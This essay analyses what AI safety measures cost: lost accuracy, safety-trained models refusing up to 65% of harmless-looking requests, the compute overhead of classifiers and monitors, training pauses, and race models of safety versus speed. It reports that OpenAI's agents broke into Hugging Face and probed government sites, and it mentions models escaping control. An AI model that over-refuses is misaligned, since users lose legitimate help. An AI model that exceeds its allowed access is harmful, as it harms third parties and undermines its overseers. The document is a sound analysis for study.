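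Some individual scores changed more than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.7 points on average, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. A developer that sells a coding assistant would care more about the drop in the coding score. Small differences between the averages also mean little, because one of the five tests has only 30 questions, and a single extra right answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

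### Harmless requests refused

A model can keep its accuracy in mathematics and still become less useful because it refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this with questions that only look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The model refused 5% of them before safety training, 35% after training with one earlier method, and 65% after training with another.

With their own method, the model at first refused 48%. When they added harmless examples to the training, refusals fell to 22%, and the model's average safety score fell from 99% to 96%. The table above shows almost no downside to making the model safer, but it omits these refusals, which users would notice.

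These percentages are much higher than a company would see in normal use, because few ordinary requests resemble harmful ones. Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for screening AI traffic, the 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month.

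### Computing for classifiers and monitors

Classifiers also require computing power every time someone uses the model. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers calculated the cost by counting the tokens each classifier would have to read and write for 1,000 random exchanges from the company's chat service. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic has since reduced the increase to roughly 1%.

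A lightweight classifier can save computing by checking every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the first adds 0.5% to the computing an exchange requires, and the second adds 25% but checks only 2% of exchanges, together they add 1% on average. However, the stronger classifier can't catch what the first one misses.

OpenAI monitors its models during training, testing and use. Simple detectors check every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If it monitored half of its computing, its total computing use would therefore rise by 10%.

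A percentage of computing may also understate what OpenAI gives up when computing is scarce. In September 2026, heavy use of its Astra model led the company to stop accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In such a month, computing used for monitoring has to be taken from research or paying customers.

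### Pauses

Safety can also directly delay development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company was concerned about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a dollar figure.

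OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

The length of a pause is only a rough guide to the delay it causes. Staff can reduce the loss by doing other useful work in the meantime, but work does not always restart all at once. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one, and in August it still had not moved many of them to more secure systems so they could restart.

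A pause also sets a company back more if its rivals keep going. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, shortly before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If Anthropic was right, spending on safeguards early can save a company time.

### Converting computing into months

Extra computing and delay are easier to compare in the same unit. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of running a model by $m$, falling costs will cancel the increase after $t$ months, where

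$$m \times 13^{-t/12} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{12 \ln m}{\ln 13}$$

A multiple of 1.25 therefore corresponds to a delay of about one month, and a multiple of 100 to about 22 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, so the last column of the table shows the delay at the 5-fold rate.

| Safeguard | Cost multiple | Months at 13-fold a year | Months at 5-fold a year |
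|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's later classifiers | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's monitoring | 1.20 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 1.237 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sparse language models that people can read | 100 to 1,000 | 22 to 32 | 34 to 52 |

By the same formula, an 11-day pause, like OpenAI's in September, is roughly equivalent to a permanent 8% increase in the cost of running a model.

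These conversions are rough even if the 13-fold estimate is right. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. For the newest models, less than three weeks of falling costs might offset a 25% increase. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which does not make safeguards cheaper to run.

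Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly models become cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general.

The formula applies to the cost of running a model with given abilities, which a developer can choose to pay instead of waiting. It also assumes that research continues at the same speed, so a 20% overhead leaves the developer about a month behind and the gap doesn't grow. If monitoring experiments slowed research by 5%, the developer would fall behind by another 0.6 months every year. Lost accuracy and refused requests can't be converted into a delay with this formula.

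### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

Lending outcomes are easier to measure than the safety of an AI model's answers. A borrower repays or defaults, and anyone with the data can calculate whether two groups have equal approval rates. There is no agreed definition of a safe answer, so researchers usually use another AI model as the judge. Xie and colleagues had to check some verdicts by hand because their judge was known to flag safe answers as harmful. With a different judge, the same training could appear more or less successful, and its measured cost could also change.

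Defaults are also common enough to count, but the worst harms from AI could be so rare that ordinary tests would never find them. If a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 0.3% of the time on similar requests. Over a billion requests, that allows almost three million failures. The studies above measure the cost of preventing common failures, so their figures may be of little use in estimating the cost of preventing a catastrophe.

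The two fields also differ in who is harmed. A lender loses its own or its investors' money when a borrower defaults, so it has a strong reason to predict defaults well. Most of the harm from an AI disaster could fall on people who have no contract with the developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to everyone is $1 billion. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected benefit is only $50 million, and it won't buy the safeguard if it cares only about money.

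### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can make this problem worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) analysed this effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. In the model, each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. Safety slows developers down, so the one with the highest capability minus $s$ wins the race. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its own $s$.

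A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e=0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two developers, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can let it win and expect $(1-e)s$. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then what it can expect to get. Overtaking is worthwhile if

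$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or full safety if that ratio is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A smaller lead or more enmity makes a disaster more likely.

The model assumes that full safety costs one unit of capability. If it costs $k$ months of progress instead, and the lead $\Delta$ is also in months, the same argument gives

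$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{k\,e}\right)$$

With a three-month lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses full safety as long as it adds no more than six months to development. If full safety adds 12 months, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and if it adds 24, a level of 0.25. In this model, a safeguard that adds one month would hardly matter to a developer with any real lead. But no safeguard measured so far provides full safety, so the true value of $k$, the time full safety adds, is unknown and could be much larger.

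*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models a race in which developers face a safety tax and buy computing power. When the tax is low, they stay safe even if they are equally capable. When it is high, which the paper considers more likely, subsidies that help the weaker developer catch up make both skimp on safety. In the formula above, the effect of a smaller lead also depends on the size of the tax. If full safety takes one month, the lead can shrink from three months to half a month without any loss of safety. If it takes 24 months, halving the three-month lead halves the leader's safety.

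Theoretical results conflict on whether developers should know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge increases the danger, because a leader that sees a close rival will cut safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the older model has a single decision, while in a continuing race each firm can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing so.

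None of these models shows how real developers behave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that American and Chinese developers already choose to minimise the alignment tax, and cites AI companies that closed safety teams. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are evidence against this, at least for a company that has just had a serious incident.

### What developers' rules say about rivals

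Several developers have published rules for when they will add safeguards or stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

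Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It has to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, because its own models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

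The reasoning makes sense for a single company, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if it is already available elsewhere. But if every careful developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can weaken but doesn't prevent them from weakening. The argument is also weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, but each additional model that might escape its developer's control adds a new risk.

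OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also wants international standards for when development should slow or stop. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. A shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, much as a rule that binds every lender leaves no exempt lender to take the safest borrowers.

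### Can safety win customers?

Some safety work improves the product, though in the race models safety only slows development. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from their retrained model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. A developer that can please users with a model less than a hundredth of the size saves far more computing than the retraining uses.

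Businesses also have reasons to pay for reliable models. A company that lets an AI agent send its email and edit its files will want one that stays within its instructions, and might switch suppliers after a serious incident. Competition could therefore push developers to spend more on this kind of safety.

Customers pay mainly for what they can notice. They can tell when a model ignores their instructions or refuses a harmless request, but they can't easily judge whether it would help someone else build a weapon. A developer could therefore win customers with a reliable model and still spend too little on preventing rare disasters that would mostly harm people other than its customers.
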